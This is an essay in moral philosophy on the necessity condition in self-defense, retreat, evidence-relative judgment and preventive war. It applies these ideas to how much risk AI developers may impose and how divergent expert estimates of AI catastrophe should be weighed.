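A less harmful way of averting a danger often leaves the defender worse off, and philosophers disagree about how much he must sacrifice to use it. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar imagines a defender who can protect his life equally well by killing his attacker or by disarming her, but disarming her would break his arm and her rib. He asks whether the defender may kill her to avoid the broken arm. Lazar subtracts the broken arm from the protection the defender gets from disarming her, so it affects the comparison in the same way as a lower chance of success.

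Suppose the defender's death would count as 100 units of harm and his broken arm as 5. Because the attacker is liable, her death counts as only 40 and her broken rib as 1. Killing her inflicts 40 units and averts 100, while disarming her inflicts 1 and averts 95, since his arm is still broken. Killing her inflicts 39 more units to avert only 5 more, so it fails the necessity test. It would pass only if her death counted as 6 units or less, hardly more than his broken arm.

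McMahan's cases of the bruise and the broken legs set rough limits. In the first, Kill or Allow Bruising, the victim must accept the bruise rather than kill, but in the second she may kill if that is a proportionate way to save her legs. Lazar's case of the broken arm falls somewhere in between. So a victim must bear some harm to spare even a would-be murderer, though not much.

### Retreat and standing one's ground

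The least harmful option is often to walk away. On the standard view, a victim who can retreat safely must do so rather than kill. But in 2005 Florida passed a "stand your ground" law, and many other American states followed. Under such a law, someone who reasonably believes that another person is about to seriously harm her may use lethal force even if she could avoid the danger by crossing the road. Florida's law drew heated debate in 2012, after George Zimmerman shot and killed Trayvon Martin there.

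Helen Frowe, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, opposes these laws mainly because defenders make mistakes. They may be wrong about whether someone is a threat, as Zimmerman was about Martin, or about whether he is to blame for being one. She thinks an innocent person's right not to be killed is far more important than anyone's right to walk on their preferred side of the road.

Retreat sometimes requires a greater sacrifice, however. According to Jonathan Quong, even a murderer keeps a right to be rescued, but this right requires only moderate sacrifices from others. In *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, Fabre (2021) examines what this implies for two cases. In the first, Albert has begun a murderous attack on Betty at a party, and she can save herself either by going home or by killing him. Quong thinks she must go home. In the second, Betty knows beforehand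 that Albert will attack her if she goes to the party. Quong thinks she may go anyway, and may kill Albert to save herself. Otherwise, a woman who could have avoided angering her abusive partner would wrong him by defending herself.

According to Quong, Albert can't demand that Betty stay at home, because he chooses whether to attack her. He resembles a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that the child's life depends on whether they pay. Fabre replies that the same is true once an attack has started, since a man who has thrown one punch still chooses whether to throw the next. She concludes that Betty doesn't wrong Albert in either case, though she leaves open whether killing him would be justified.

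Fabre's reply is good, but the two cases may still differ in how much must be given up. Betty loses an evening if she leaves one party, whereas she would lose much of her freedom if she stayed away from every place where a violent man might turn up. Quong grants that some precautions of this kind are not onerous, but people who must take them every day give up a good deal.

Frowe accepts that honour can justify standing one's ground, as it might justify futile resistance, but she limits the force it can justify. She thinks a victim may break her attacker's wrist to defend her moral standing, but may not kill, blind or paralyse him.

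Bowen doubts that defending honour justifies even this much. If a victim's honour is threatened only when the attack takes place, she can avert the threat by walking away. If the attacker has already violated her honour by setting out to harm her, hurting him can only restore it, and she could do that just as well the next day. Even if she may break his leg for her honour, killing him goes far beyond that. Bowen suggests that someone might give up a month of life to avoid a broken leg. On that estimate, the unjustified part of the harm in killing him is about as bad as being killed a month later.

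So honour doesn't support a law that lets people kill when they could walk away. *Stand Your Ground*, a 2019 handbook chapter, concludes that a weaker necessity condition wouldn't support such laws either.

### Steinhoff on the purpose of the requirement

All this assumes that a defender must give something up for the attacker's sake. Steinhoff (2015) rejects this in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*. In his example, Frank tries to kill you because he doesn't like your nose, and you could stop him as easily with a taser as with a revolver. Steinhoff thinks Frank could not complain if you shot him, because Frank was about to use unnecessary force himself. But he thinks shooting Frank would still be wrong, because you can never be completely certain that an apparent murderer is guilty. Your attacker might be like Mary, whom a villain has drugged and who attacks you while hallucinating.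 On Steinhoff's view, the necessity condition is a precaution that protects innocent people like her.

Steinhoff therefore holds that a defender may run extra risk to spare a culpable attacker but doesn't have to. Following German law, he requires the defender to use the mildest of the means that promise "a safe, instant and conclusive defense". If no option promises that, the defender must choose the mildest of those with the best prospects.

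The defender also does not have to find the literally least harmful means. Steinhoff imagines a cowboy who sees a hired killer in a mirror, spins round and shoots him. It later turns out that the killer had a rare condition and would have fled in panic if anyone had said "Boo". A rule requiring the least harmful means would have forbidden the shot, and the cowboy would have had to let himself be killed because he had no way of knowing about the condition.

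Judging by the evidence, as Lazar does, gives the same answer about the cowboy, but he and Steinhoff disagree about extra risk to the defender. Steinhoff describes attacks in which a gun makes the defender practically certain to survive and a taser gives him a 99% chance. If defenders always used tasers, one defender would die for every 100 attacks on average. Lazar lets an innocent person kill as many culpable attackers as he must to save his life, even 100 of them. Steinhoff asks why the same person may not kill one attacker to avoid a 1% risk of death. For someone who would otherwise live another 40 years, that risk takes away almost five months of life on average, which on Bowen's estimate is worse than a broken leg.

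One reply is that the killings avert different amounts of risk. If each of 100 attackers would kill the defender unless stopped, killing any one of them averts a lethal threat. If a taser has a 99% chance of stopping an attacker, killing that attacker instead averts only the remaining 1% risk, and it is much harder to justify killing someone for so small a reduction.

Steinhoff's own account of the purpose also creates a difficulty. If two in every 100 apparent murderers were really like Mary, always using a gun would save one innocent defender and kill two innocent attackers. He would reply that defenders are required to take fair precautions, not to minimise innocent deaths overall. He also thinks nobody has to risk life or limb for an innocent attacker. German law requires people to retreat from innocent attackers but not from culpable ones. Even when the attacker is innocent, they need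 not accept a greater danger to their lives or bodies. Fabre is inclined to ask more of a defender when the attacker has made a blameless mistake, for example by confusing her with a violent twin.

### Sparing bystanders, and choosing for others

Steinhoff is generous to defenders only when the harm falls on attackers. He holds that harm to bystanders requires a separate justification. This makes a large difference in McMahan's case of the two culpable attackers, where the victim can kill the attackers, which gives her a 99% chance of survival and leaves her with a minor injury, or kill a bystander, which makes her survival certain. McMahan holds that she must kill the attackers. To spare the bystander, she therefore has to accept the injury and a 1% risk of death, a risk Steinhoff would not ask her to take to spare an attacker.

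In war, soldiers and their commanders often face this choice. Lazar imagines a commander who must kill 20 elite enemy fighters hiding in an apartment block, where 50 civilians also live. Artillery would probably kill the fighters, but also many civilians. Snipers would endanger no civilians, but a few fighters would probably escape. Even if the artillery would be proportionate, Lazar thinks the commander should use the snipers and accept a less complete success.

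Lazar treats soldiers' own safety in the same way. Soldiers have to ask whether reducing their own risk justifies increasing the risk to civilians. He acknowledges the worry that people will weigh such things in their own favour. He answers that we should argue openly about how much each consideration should count, because a fixed rule would only impose one view.

Some philosophers think each person has an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give her own interests somewhat more weight than a stranger's. Quong uses this idea to explain why people may sometimes kill an innocent person who threatens them. He even thinks a man may turn a runaway trolley away from himself and towards someone else, if he has made no special promise to protect that person. Fabre, crediting Frowe, objects that his account presupposes a controversial permission to kill bystanders as a side effect of saving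 oneself.

Third parties have less freedom than victims. A passer-by whose own life is not in danger has no interests of her own to favour, so a prerogative to favour one's own interests doesn't allow her to put the victim ahead of a bystander. McMahan suspects that someone with a duty to defend the victim also may not let the victim's legs be broken to spare the attacker, at least when neither option would be worse for the defender.

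### Who bears the cost of safer AI

None of these philosophers wrote about AI in these works, so extending their views to AI developers is an inference. Häggström's taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. If each of them would otherwise live for another 40 years, that risk would shorten each of their lives by 146 days on average, and nobody sensible would agree to that trade.

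Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Häggström compared the driver with Sam Altman, the company's head. He argued that in both cases the possible harm was many orders of magnitude greater than the intended benefit. He granted that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but pointed out that the possible harm was also far greater, at eight billion lives rather than four.

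Those who want to build advanced AI can reply that this comparison understates its benefits. Bostrom's figure is 170,000 deaths a day. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths, then a 1% risk of killing everyone means as many expected deaths as a delay of about 470 days. A year's delay that removed the whole 1% risk would therefore be worthwhile, but not by much. Counting years of life instead of lives, as Bostrom does in his models, could change the result.

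This is a serious reply to Häggström's claim about orders of magnitude, at least for AI that would end most disease. It is a weaker justification for releasing a particular chatbot in August instead of the following February, because few patients would die from that delay. Even when a delay would cause deaths, the companies' losses are a separate consideration.

Suppose a company can release a general AI system now or spend a year making it safer. If it waits, it will lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and some patients will die before new treatments arrive. The patients' deaths count directly against waiting because they are among the harms the AI is supposed to prevent. The company's profits don't protect anyone from harm, so on Hurka's account of which benefits count, they would not justify endangering bystanders, just as arms makers' profits would not justify a war.

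Money is also easier to replace than years of life. If a year's delay would make everyone safer, a government could compensate the company from taxes, spreading the cost among the people who benefit, but it could not give a dead patient back the years she lost. So lost revenue is at most a reason to pay a company to wait.

A company might have a better excuse for rejecting a less harmful option if choosing it would let a more reckless rival take the lead. The relevant loss is then the added danger to the public, and the company has to show that this danger is real. One test is whether anyone besides the company would lose if an equally careful competitor took the lead instead. If not, the company's loss should carry little weight against a risk to other people's lives.

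The usual reason for allowing a defender the prerogative to favour herself is that she has only one life, and it would be too much to ask her to treat it as just one among billions. A company that claimed the same prerogative couldn't rely on this reason, because it has no life to lose in this sense. Lazar counts corporations as group agents, meaning groups that can make decisions and be responsible for what they do, but it doesn't follow that they may favour themselves as a person may. He also argues that people who inflict harm together should set aside their "personal bookkeeping" and choose what is best overall.

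Employees and shareholders stand to lose mostly money from a delay, while a catastrophe could kill them too. Executives may have promised to serve their shareholders' interests, as a bodyguard promises to protect a client. Such a promise can give them extra duties to the shareholders, but it can't remove the rights of people who never agreed to it. Häggström thinks commercial incentives help explain why companies race ahead, but adds that explaining this behavior doesn't automatically excuse it.

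Companies also can't justify going ahead by citing a loss they would cause themselves. Suppose one threatened to withhold its existing medical software unless regulators let it release an unsafe system. The patients' loss would be real, and regulators might have to take it into account, but the company, like Quong's kidnapper, couldn't use it to justify the release.

Patients have a much stronger claim, though it has limits too. A woman with heart disease may accept a dangerous operation to save her own life, but on most views she may not save herself by a method that could kill her neighbours. A developer acting on her behalf has even less permission to endanger them, because its own life is not at stake. But if McMahan is right about third parties, a government with a duty to protect her can't simply give up her chance of a cure the way she might, and has to count her death in full, along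 with the risk to everyone else.

A delay would also harm some people more than others. As Bostrom notes, the elderly and the gravely ill have the least time left, so many of them would die waiting, while younger people would gain most of the added safety. A government that chose to wait would therefore owe the old and the sick practical help as well as an explanation, and it could begin by spending more on their care and on ordinary medical research during the delay.

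## Facts, evidence and disputed risk estimates

How long a government should delay general AI depends on how much risk the delay would remove, which nobody knows. Defenders also often have to act without knowing the facts, and philosophers disagree about how to judge whether the harm they cause is necessary. Under the fact-relative standard, a harm is necessary only if no better option actually existed, whether or not anyone could have known of one. Under the evidence-relative standard, it is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would have seen no better option.

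Three cases in Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* show that judging necessity by the facts and judging it by the evidence can give opposite verdicts. One defender kills because he doesn't know about a hidden button that would have protected him. Another fires a shot to the leg that happens to sever an artery and kill. A third throws a grenade that luckily kills nobody. Judged by the facts, the first two killed unnecessarily and the third did what was necessary. Judged by the evidence, all three verdicts are reversed, and most people would agree with the reversed verdicts.

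Lazar has a further reason for judging necessity by the evidence rather than the facts. In almost every real attack, a bullet in exactly the right place and at the right angle would disable the attacker without killing her. Defenders know that such a shot exists, but not where to aim. If the facts decided what is necessary, lethal defense would almost never be permissible, though it might be excusable. Lazar calls this "a very short route to pacifism". The argument won't persuade a pacifist, and Lazar doesn't claim that the fact-relative standard is mistaken, only that it is the wrong one for people who want to know when killing is justified.

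Lazar suspects that an account of necessity based only on the facts can't legitimately appeal to risk, even though grenades are generally riskier than rifles. A grenade thrown in exactly the same way, at exactly the same spot, would presumably have the same result every time, so it counts as risky only under a vague description. The same may be true of AI. Described in enough detail, a particular system either will cause a catastrophe or won't, and a "6% risk" summarizes somebody's evidence.

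### The case for the facts

Lazar names Judith Jarvis Thomson as the most prominent defender of the fact-relative approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson holds that people lack a right not to be killed if they will otherwise violate someone else's right, whatever they know or intend. It seems to follow that a defender who shoots a harmless stranger lacks this justification, however good his evidence was, because the stranger was not going to violate anyone's rights.

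Helen Frowe combines the two standards. In her example, an actor rehearsing a gangster play points a replica gun at a passer-by and says, "I'm going to kill you." Frowe thinks the passer-by is permitted to kill him, because a rule about self-defense has to guide people in advance and they can act only on how things appear. But she denies that the actor is liable, since he doesn't actually threaten anyone.

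Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe’s “Practical Account of Self-Defence”* (2013), replies that rules about facts guide people perfectly well. A recipe that calls for three cups of flour still guides the cook, even though someone could have filled the jar with a powder that only looks like flour. He would say that the passer-by acts wrongly but has an excuse. He adds that Frowe's own rule requires a reasonable belief, but an unreasonable person may not know that he is being unreasonable. So her rule, too, can treat people differently when they can't tell their situations apart.

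His best argument concerns third parties. Suppose a police officer knows that the gun is a replica. If shooting the actor is wrong, she should stop it. If it is permissible, as Frowe says, it is unclear whether she may interfere. Knowing that the actor isn't liable doesn't settle the matter, because harming someone who isn't liable is sometimes justified as the lesser evil.

The comparison with recipes is weaker. The instruction "use flour" is enough in a recipe because the cook's jar nearly always contains flour. A cook who thought there was a 10% chance that the jar contained poison would also need to know how sure to be before baking. "Build AI only if it is safe" similarly omits how sure developers must be that the AI is safe before they build it.

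Patrick Tomlin, in his work on what he calls subjective proportionality, argues that comparing expected harm with expected good is too simple a way to handle such doubts. One difficulty is that an injury to an innocent person counts for more than the same injury to a murderer. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in ten chance that a stranger is about to kill her, and she can stop him by breaking his arm. The expected harm she prevents, a tenth of a death, may well be worse than a broken arm. But there is a nine in ten chance that she would be injuring someone who had done nothing, so she can't weigh the injury until she has considered both possibilities. This difficulty is smaller for AI, because most of the people it endangers are bystanders whether or not it turns out to be safe.

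### Complaints about reasonable mistakes

A homeowner reasonably mistakes an innocent visitor for an escaped murderer because the visitor is the murderer's identical twin. If she shoots the visitor, he can complain that she harmed him when he had done nothing to lose his right against it, though not that she was careless or malicious. Steinhoff and Frowe can both accept that he has this complaint, which would support a claim to compensation, although they disagree about whether she acted permissibly.

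Whether the visitor may kill the homeowner first is more controversial. On the responsibility view he may, because she chose to risk acting on her belief and it is fairer that she bear the loss. *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution* (Strawser 2023) argues that liability depends on whether a person violates the norms that apply given her evidence, which suggests that the homeowner is not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the case that supports this view. If her evidence is that the visitor will murder her child, she is arguably required to shoot, and it seems unfair that she should lose her rights by meeting that requirement.

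An AI developer might instead reasonably but wrongly believe that its system endangers nobody, or that building the system is the lesser evil. Jonathan Quong grounds liability in treating people as if they lacked rights that they have. The developer doesn't do that, since someone who appeals to the lesser evil admits that the people at risk have rights. David Clark objects that Quong's account therefore excuses too many people, and that mistakes about whether one is endangering others can also make a person liable. If Clark is right, a developer could be liable for an honest error about safety. The people harmed would have a complaint either way.

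### How far the experts disagree

Nearly all of this work uses examples with one defender and one body of evidence. The homeowner's neighbours, who had seen the same news report, would probably have made the same mistake. But people who have studied AI can read the same research and reach very different conclusions about the danger.

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90%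 of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The question's wording and researchers' willingness to take part may both have affected the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says that respondents were randomly given one of three versions of the question, and that the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about 20,000 researchers were invited. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction.

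More recent surveys ask about different outcomes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. In May and June 2026, its organisers asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

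The same survey counts against the argument that AI is needed to reduce catastrophic risk, because its figures suggest that the experts expect rapid progress to add more of that risk than it removes. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 15%. With slow progress, the experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% suggests a total of about 7%. This comparison is inexact because medians don't combine exactly, and the forecasts are about fast and slow worlds, not the effect of any one project.

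For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in several rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a probability of about 17% that AI pursuing unintended goals would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030, or 9% if governments and organisations took pragmatic precautions. But "catastrophe" included $100 billion of financial damage, which is far less severe than extinction. Because precautions changed the estimate so much, an estimate is of little use unless it specifies which precautions people will take.

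Risk estimates vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. It attributes the gap from the 2023 result partly to the audience having chosen to attend. An earlier project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.12%.

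### The four options under different estimates

Disagreement on this scale can reverse the result of the necessity test. In the invented example of four options, narrow AI added 0.5 points of risk, general AI after a delay added 3, and general AI now added 6. With those figures, and with added risk counted double, building general AI now was worse than doing without advanced AI. If the true figures are a tenth as large, building it now is the best option under the same weighting, with a weighted net risk reduction of 6.8 points, compared with 5.4 for waiting and 2.9 for narrow AI.

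If the three added risks rise and fall in proportion while the protection stays the same, the best option depends on the risk of building general AI now:

| Risk added by general AI now | Best option when added risk counts double |
|---|---|
| Below 2 points | D. General AI now |
| 2 to 3.6 points | C. General AI after a delay |
| 3.6 to 18 points | B. Narrow AI |
| Above 18 points | A. No advanced AI |

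The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would support building general AI now, the researchers' median of 5% would support building narrow AI, and the worried experts' 20% would support building no advanced AI. These comparisons are rough, because respondents were estimating the danger from all AI, and one government's programme would add only part of it. But the choice here depends more on the risk estimate than on the moral weights, because the weights considered so far range from one to about six, while the estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

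### Whose estimate to use

The simplest rule, letting each developer use its own honest estimate of the risk, is a poor one when many developers could each endanger everyone. If ten companies estimate the risk and each makes some error, the company that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. The estimate behind the decision to go ahead will therefore tend to be too low, even if every company is honest.

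Lazar's definition refers instead to a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence. This excludes wishful thinking, but he does not specify what counts as reasonable or when evidence counts as available. The omission hardly matters when a man is facing a gun, but it matters a lot for AI, because one researcher may reasonably estimate the risk at 1% and another at 20%, and these estimates lead to different results in the table.

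Averaging the two estimates gives different results depending on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which favours narrow AI. The geometric mean, which Aaronson used to reach his 2%, is about 1.5%, which favours building general AI now. The arithmetic mean seems right here. If there is a 50% chance that the worried experts are right and the risk is 20%, that alone makes the overall risk 10%.

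An average also depends on whose opinions go into it. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Adding the models to an average would mostly count the same human opinions again.

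Another rule would use an estimate that the people at risk could accept. They have a strong claim to a say, and many are worried, according to a poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But letting the public choose the estimate would not always be the cautious policy. In the 2026 panel survey, members of the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%.

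It would be better to ask people to accept a method for estimating the risk than a particular estimate. For example, a government could appoint an independent panel, let both worried and unworried groups nominate members, and require it to publish its reasons. Patients who would lose from a delay should also have a say, since they can object if the risk is exaggerated, just as others can object if it is understated. This approach combines the idea of a reasonable outsider with fairness to the people at risk, and seems more defensible than any of the other rules alone.

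### Self-interest and private evidence

A developer is badly placed to choose the risk estimate. The experts in the 272-person study thought that the public and the users of AI were the most vulnerable to its risks, while developers and governments had the main responsibility for dealing with them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that a developer who slows down to invest in safety is at a competitive disadvantage. So a company's low estimate deserves some suspicion, and more attention is due to a high estimate from inside a company, such as the one reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Even a high estimate isn't conclusive, because it can also advertise how powerful a product is.

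Developers have evidence that outsiders lack, such as unpublished test results. If those results are worse than outsiders expect, the developer has to act on them, just as a defender who knows about the hidden button has to press it. If they are better, they may justify the developer's confidence, but nobody else has a reason to share that confidence until they can check the results. So a regulator who hasn't seen them might be right to stop a project even if the developer was right to propose it. The remedy is for the developer to show the regulator the results, confidentially if publishing them would be dangerous.

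### Whether developers must investigate first

Frowe thinks self-defense is special because its urgency leaves no time for the investigation that morality requires elsewhere. Steinhoff answers that the defender may die if he hesitates, but an innocent person may die if he doesn't, and that such high stakes require high standards of evidence. He adds that high standards are practical in self-defense because people rarely need to defend themselves, whereas someone who investigated the ownership of every umbrella would never get anything done.

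Frowe's argument is plausible for someone who has two seconds to decide, but it is little help to AI companies, which plan their systems over months or years. They might say that a rival is about to overtake them, but that is a reason to investigate quickly or begin earlier, and they can usually run safety tests alongside other work.

The four options illustrate how much an investigation could be worth. Suppose a government thinks the original risk figures are equally likely to be right or ten times too high, and it counts added risk double. If it has to choose at once, general AI after a delay is best, with an expected weighted net reduction of 2.7 points. If it could first find out which figures were right, it would choose narrow AI if the original figures were right, for 2 points, and general AI now if they were too high, for 6.8. The average is 4.4 points, so finding out would be worth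 1.7 points of risk, minus any harm people suffered during the wait.

Real tests are less conclusive, so they would be worth less. Some would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the decision. The duty to investigate therefore has a limit, and a critic can't justify delaying forever by always proposing one more study.

A developer can't avoid the duty by choosing not to look for safer designs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a victim who destroys his own taser and then has only a gun to stop his attacker. Shooting the attacker then seems unlikely to meet the necessity condition, at least if the victim destroyed the taser during the attack. A company that cancels a test for fear of finding a safer design has done something similar, and it can't then claim that, on its evidence, no safer design was available.

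## Threats that are not yet present

A defender with two seconds to act has no time to investigate, but many of the dangers that advanced AI is supposed to reduce may be years away. The law forbids using force against a threat until it is imminent, meaning about to happen. War against an imminent attack is preemptive, and war against a more distant one is preventive. In *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, Allhoff (2019) describes Israel's 1967 bombing of Egypt's airfields as preemptive, because Egypt had mobilised on Israel's border, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as preventive, because the United States was at most a future threat to Japan.

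### From the *Caroline* to preventive war

In 1837 British forces seized the *Caroline*, a ship that was helping Canadian rebels from the American side of the border, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His formula treats imminence as part of necessity, since a defender who has run out of time has no alternatives.

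The United Nations Charter is stricter still, because it allows self-defense only "if an armed attack occurs". McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, suggests that this may once have seemed reasonable, since war is usually disastrous and a state could often defend itself after the enemy had struck. Roscini (2026) reports in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that several legal scholars also accept force against an imminent attack, though this remains disputed. A merely possible attack gives no legal ground for force. Roscini counts an attack as imminent only if it is unavoidable and so close that no time remains to try anything else.

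Governments have tried to broaden the meaning of "imminent". In 2002 the Bush administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The Obama administration, defending drone strikes on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda, said that imminence must take account of the "relevant window of opportunity". Allhoff objects that a closing window of opportunity may make force necessary but doesn't make an attack imminent.

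Some philosophers, including Michael Walzer, take positions between Webster's and Bush's. Walzer thinks a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires that its enemy has shown an intention to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. He does not think a neighbour's growing power is enough to justify a first strike.

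David Luban considers what would happen if every state followed the same rule. In *Defending Imminence* (2004), Ferzan reports Luban's point that all governments develop weapons, form alliances and station troops. If such choices justified war, war would become "too ordinary", and two rivals could each attack to stop the other from attacking first. But Luban allows a narrow exception for states with a record of violence that are building up the means to attack again.

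Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to permit preventive force, but they would require a government to make its case to an international body first. Impartial investigators would later check the government's claims, and it would face penalties if they were false. The Iraq war shows why such checks might be useful. The United States invaded in 2003 partly to prevent an attack with weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no such weapons.

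### Whether imminence is only evidence of necessity

Allhoff thinks imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. In a Nebraska case, a prisoner named Schroeder stabbed his cellmate, who had threatened to assault him during the night and then gone to sleep. The court rejected Schroeder's plea of self-defense because no attack was imminent. Allhoff would have rejected it because the stabbing was unnecessary, since Schroeder could have asked the warden for help that night. If Schroeder had shown that nobody would help him, Allhoff thinks his plea should perhaps have succeeded. On this view, time before an attack matters because it usually gives a defender other ways to avoid harm, and a defender who has no other way need not wait.

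A case from the criminal law theorist Paul Robinson seems to support this. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. In Robinson's version, the kidnapper brings food every morning, which gives the captive a daily chance to kill him and escape. To make the case harder, suppose the captive's only chance is today. If he must wait until the killing is imminent, he will die, so surely he may act today.

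Ferzan agrees, but for a different reason. The kidnapping is itself a continuing attack, and the captive could use deadly force to escape even if the kidnapper had promised to release him for a ransom. So the case doesn't show that people may kill before anyone has attacked them. She reasons the same way about Judy Norman, a North Carolina woman who shot her husband while he slept. He had beaten her for years and forced her into prostitution, and whenever she left, he found her and brought her back. The state's highest court held that she could not plead self-defense because the danger wasn't imminent. Ferzan thinks that if Norman couldn't escape, she was a hostage, and that this was enough to justify the killing.

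The idea of a continuing attack may also help answer an objection by the philosopher David Rodin, which McMahan (2004) sets out to rebut in *War as Self-Defense*. Rodin argues that individual self-defense can't explain why soldiers may kill sleeping enemies, since sleeping people pose no imminent threat. But if the sleeping soldiers' army has already invaded, they are part of an attack that is still going on.

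A case by Robert Schopp separates time from necessity more clearly. Two hikers are crossing a desert, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other. The attacker now passes the victim, who has sprained an ankle, and vows to fill his own canteen at the next water hole and then poison it. The victim must stop him now or die of thirst later. Ferzan allows the victim to act, and concedes that the imminence requirement is sometimes too restrictive. In her view, force is justified because the attacker is already engaged in aggression. She therefore defends imminence less because of time than because of conduct, since self-defense is a response to aggression and imminence normally marks the point at which aggression begins.

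In Ferzan's main example, which she adapts from Larry Alexander, a man is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend suspects nothing, but he is jealous, always armed and quick to shoot, and his wife will confess sooner or later. When she does, the lover will have no chance of defending himself. If necessity were enough, the lover would be permitted to kill his friend now, before the friend had even a hostile thought. Ferzan thinks this would be self-preference and not self-defense, much as it was for the shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy.

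Allhoff replies that the lover could move away or ask the police for protection, so the killing would not be necessary. He adds that if the lover really had no other way to survive, he may kill his friend, because nobody has to wait for certain death. Allhoff grants that the law may still need an imminence rule in practice, to restrain people who are too quick to believe that force is necessary.

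The first reply is sensible and probably covers nearly every real case. The second is hard to accept, because people do sometimes have to wait for death. A patient with a failing heart may not kill a healthy stranger to take his, even if it is certain that nothing else would save her. The friend in Ferzan's example will one day be dangerous, but so far he has done no more than the stranger to lose his right to life.

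Another of Ferzan's objections is weaker. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a man will try to kill a woman. If she strikes first, she has a 70% chance of stopping him, but if she waits until he attacks, her chance falls to 30%. Striking first would cut her risk of death from 21% (0.3 × 0.7) to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so a rule that let her act as early as effective defense required would let her strike now. But if stopping him means killing him, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that she would kill a man who was never going to attack her. Lazar's necessity test includes that risk, which a 12-percentage-point reduction in her own risk hardly justifies. The objection therefore defeats a rule based only on the defender's chances, but not a test that compares harm with protection.

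### Liability before an attack

The remaining dispute is whether someone who has not yet attacked can be liable. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, compares preventive war with punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. One objection to such punishment is that predictions are unreliable, so much of it would be unnecessary. McMahan thinks a deeper objection is that people become liable to punishment only by doing wrong. He thinks a similar idea best explains why Grotius and other classical theorists opposed preventive war. On this view, a country's people keep their rights against attack until the country does something that makes it answerable for a threat.

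Elsewhere McMahan argues for limited exceptions. He thinks forming an intention to attack unjustly can be enough to make someone liable. Even soldiers who know nothing of their government's plans may be liable if they chose to join the army and would probably obey an order to fight. Like the careful driver, they have chosen to do something that might endanger innocent people. Ferzan doubts that an intention is enough, because intentions are hard to distinguish from passing wishes and people often change their minds.

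Even on McMahan's more permissive view, ordinary civilians are not liable, and preventive wars kill them. Suppose a preventive war would kill 10,000 civilians and be certain to stop an attack that would kill 100,000 people. If the attack were otherwise certain, the war would save ten people for each civilian it killed. If the chance of attack were only 30%, it would save an average of three, fewer than the five that most people seem to require in the trolley case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same adjustment by counting the expected threat, which allows for the chance that the threat never arrives.

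### AI as protection against distant dangers

These arguments concern force against people, so applying them to AI is an inference. A harmless precaution doesn't need an imminent threat to justify it. A town may build a flood wall decades before a flood, and a government may stockpile vaccines for a disease that doesn't yet exist. General AI is not harmless, so it can't be justified in the same way.

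If Ferzan is right, AI built to prevent a natural pandemic can't count as self-defense, however close the pandemic is, because there is no aggressor. Future wars and rival AI systems might involve aggressors, but a government that may start a war in 15 years, or a foreign laboratory that has only begun to design a system, has probably not yet done anything to become liable to attack. Their lack of liability would matter a great deal if a developer planned to use its AI against them, for example by disabling the laboratory's computers. It matters less if the developer only plans to build its own system first, because that mainly endangers bystanders, who won't become liable whatever the rival does.

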